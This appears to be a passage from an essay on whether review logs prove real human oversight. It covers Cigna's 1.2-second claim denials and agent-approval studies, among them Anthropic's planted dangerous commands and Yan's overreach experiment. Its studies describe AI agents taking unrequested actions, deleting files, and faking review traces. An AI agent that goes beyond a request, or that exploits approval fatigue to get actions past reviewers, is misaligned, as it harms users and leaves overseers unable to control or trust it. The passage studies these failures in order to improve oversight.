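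Patients sued, and their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) uses the 1.2 seconds to argue that the review was not real. Cigna replies in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that the figure is inaccurate and wouldn't support the claims anyway. According to Cigna, its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code and the relevant policy, and could work quickly because the policies already reflected the scientific evidence.

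If the average of 1.2 seconds per case is right, it rules out careful reading of almost every file, just as an answer can come too fast for anyone to have read the question. At that rate, 300,000 cases take 100 hours in total. Even if the doctors had spent all of that time on cases they reviewed for two minutes each, they could have reviewed only 3,000, or 1%.

It does not show that the denials were wrong, since a simple comparison of codes may often give the right answer. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that about 80% of the denials that Cigna customers appealed were overturned, but people are more likely to appeal a denial they think is wrong. ProPublica found a document in which Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. If 5% appealed and 80% of those appeals succeeded, 4% of all denials were overturned, and the appeals would provide little evidence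 about the other 95%.

In this dispute, though, the process matters as well as the result, because the patients argue that their health plans and California law required a doctor to decide whether each treatment was medically necessary. In 2025, Judge Dale Drozd allowed part of the case to proceed. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), he rejected the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He was ruling on whether the patients' claim was plausible, and the court has yet to decide whether it is true. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, the two sides proposed to spend until March 2027 arguing in writing over whether the case can be a class action.

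### Approving what an AI agent does

AI agents take actions such as running commands, sending messages or deleting files. Many ask a person to approve each action, so the log records human oversight. But the person has to click to continue, and clicking takes almost no effort.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission. Anthropic thinks many users are clicking "approve" reflexively. The approval rate can't establish this, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the actions were safe. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they do sometimes refuse, but plans may need changing more often than routine commands do.

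High override rates for drug alerts are ambiguous in the same way. A doctor who overrides 95 of every 100 alerts may have stopped reading them, or those 95 may have been irrelevant to her patients. To find out, someone has to check what she did about the other five.

To test whether reviewers catch a planted error, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on code with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. This fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner, so the late commands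 may have gone to less careful people.

Anthropic published these results to support its decision to replace manual approval with an automated check by default. The check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It missed 116, and the testers refused only six of those, so asking people to approve whatever the check had allowed would have blocked few more. But the testers were not protecting their own files, and the announcement does not report how many safe commands the check blocked in the experiment.

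Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, also checked whether the agent could finish the work people had asked for. In this experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. The agent completed most of the required actions under all three designs.

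| Design | Unrequested actions that went through |
|---|---|
| The person approves each action | 40% |
| A model reviews each action | 46% |
| The person sets rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 60% |

People who had to approve each action stopped more than half of the unrequested ones, which was much better than Anthropic's testers did. They saw only 18 requests, and many of the actions involved familiar things such as spending money.

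Reducing the number of clicks doesn't guarantee that people think harder about the remaining ones. In Yan's study, setting rules in advance reduced the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but people in that group let through more unrequested actions, which doesn't fit a simple account of fatigue. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the unrequested actions when the agent asked. Of the 148 that went through, 133 had a person's explicit approval.

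An approval request may not contain enough information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the request did not make clear what the action would do. For example, if a person is asked to approve a short command that runs a script, but isn't shown the script, she could study the command for ten minutes and still not know whether it was safe.

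In other cases, each action looks harmless, but together they do something forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment on this problem in which 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about an agent's requests. Two of its four interfaces contain the same facts, but one lists them chronologically and the other organises them by their combined consequences. The experiment includes both legitimate and unsafe requests and measures decision time, so it can test whether slower reviewers are better at telling the two apart.

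### What people might do once traces count

Participants in most of these studies had no reason to fake a trace. Liu and colleagues' participants knew that an extension was logging them and that they might lose pay if they didn't take the work seriously, but they didn't know which actions would count as overreliance. The studies therefore can't show whether traces pass the fifth test, which is whether they still work when people know that someone is counting the traces.

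The clearest evidence so far is that people avoid checks they find tiresome. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have turned off permission requests or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off. In 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the actions had gone through on automatic approval. These people were saving themselves trouble rather than trying to impress an employer, but their logs can still mislead an auditor who sees that every action was approved and doesn't know whether a person or a setting approved it.

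Employers also use traces in ways that could discourage careful work. According to ProPublica, Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard of how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. A doctor who opened every file would have looked slow. ProPublica does not report whether the scorecards changed how doctors worked.

People might also sit out a minimum reading time or click through every compulsory page without reading, but this has not yet been shown. Mishra and colleagues' participants followed most of the AI's wrong advice despite a minimum viewing time, but they had no target to meet.

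AI tools could make these traces much easier to fake. An agent that controls a browser can open every citation, scroll down each page and wait. A chatbot can write a specific objection to an argument, and the user can paste it into a compulsory text box without understanding it. Even if the objection were correct, it would be evidence of the chatbot's judgement, not the user's. We don't know how often people do this to satisfy an employer or a teacher.

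### Minimum effort as a safeguard

A supporter of minimum checks can accept all of this and still argue that a check that catches the worst cases is useful even if it doesn't measure good judgement. Nobody can review a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, and an insurer that looked at its own logs would find such reviews without a sophisticated detector.

A minimum time also makes pretending to review a case take longer. If Cigna's doctors had had to spend 30 seconds on each case, the 300,000 denials would have taken 2,500 hours instead of 100, even if nobody had read anything. Doctors would have lost much of the time they saved by pretending, and a doctor who has to look at a file for 30 seconds anyway has less reason not to read some of it.

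This is a good argument for a low minimum review time, provided that employers use it only to flag reviews that fall short. Those reviews deserve a second look, though there may be an innocent explanation, such as the reviewer having already studied the case. Employers should give no credit for exceeding the minimum, because a reviewer can do that just by waiting.

A high minimum review time could do harm. Suppose a reviewer has eight hours for 200 simple cases and 40 difficult ones. If she spends 15 seconds on each simple case, she has almost 11 minutes for each difficult one. If she has to spend at least a minute on every case, she has only seven. She would look more diligent, because her log would show no suspiciously short reviews, but she would have less time for the cases where it matters most.

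Employers can also plant errors in ordinary work, as Anthropic did with its testers, and include error-free items of the same kind so that reviewers can't succeed by rejecting everything. Reviewers can't pass such a test just by waiting or clicking, although they could still give the work to an AI. The results are imprecise for individuals. A reviewer who catches five of ten planted errors might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%, so an employer would need many more planted errors to compare two people fairly. With a team of 50 reviewers and ten planted errors each, the employer could measure the average catch rate to within about five percentage points.
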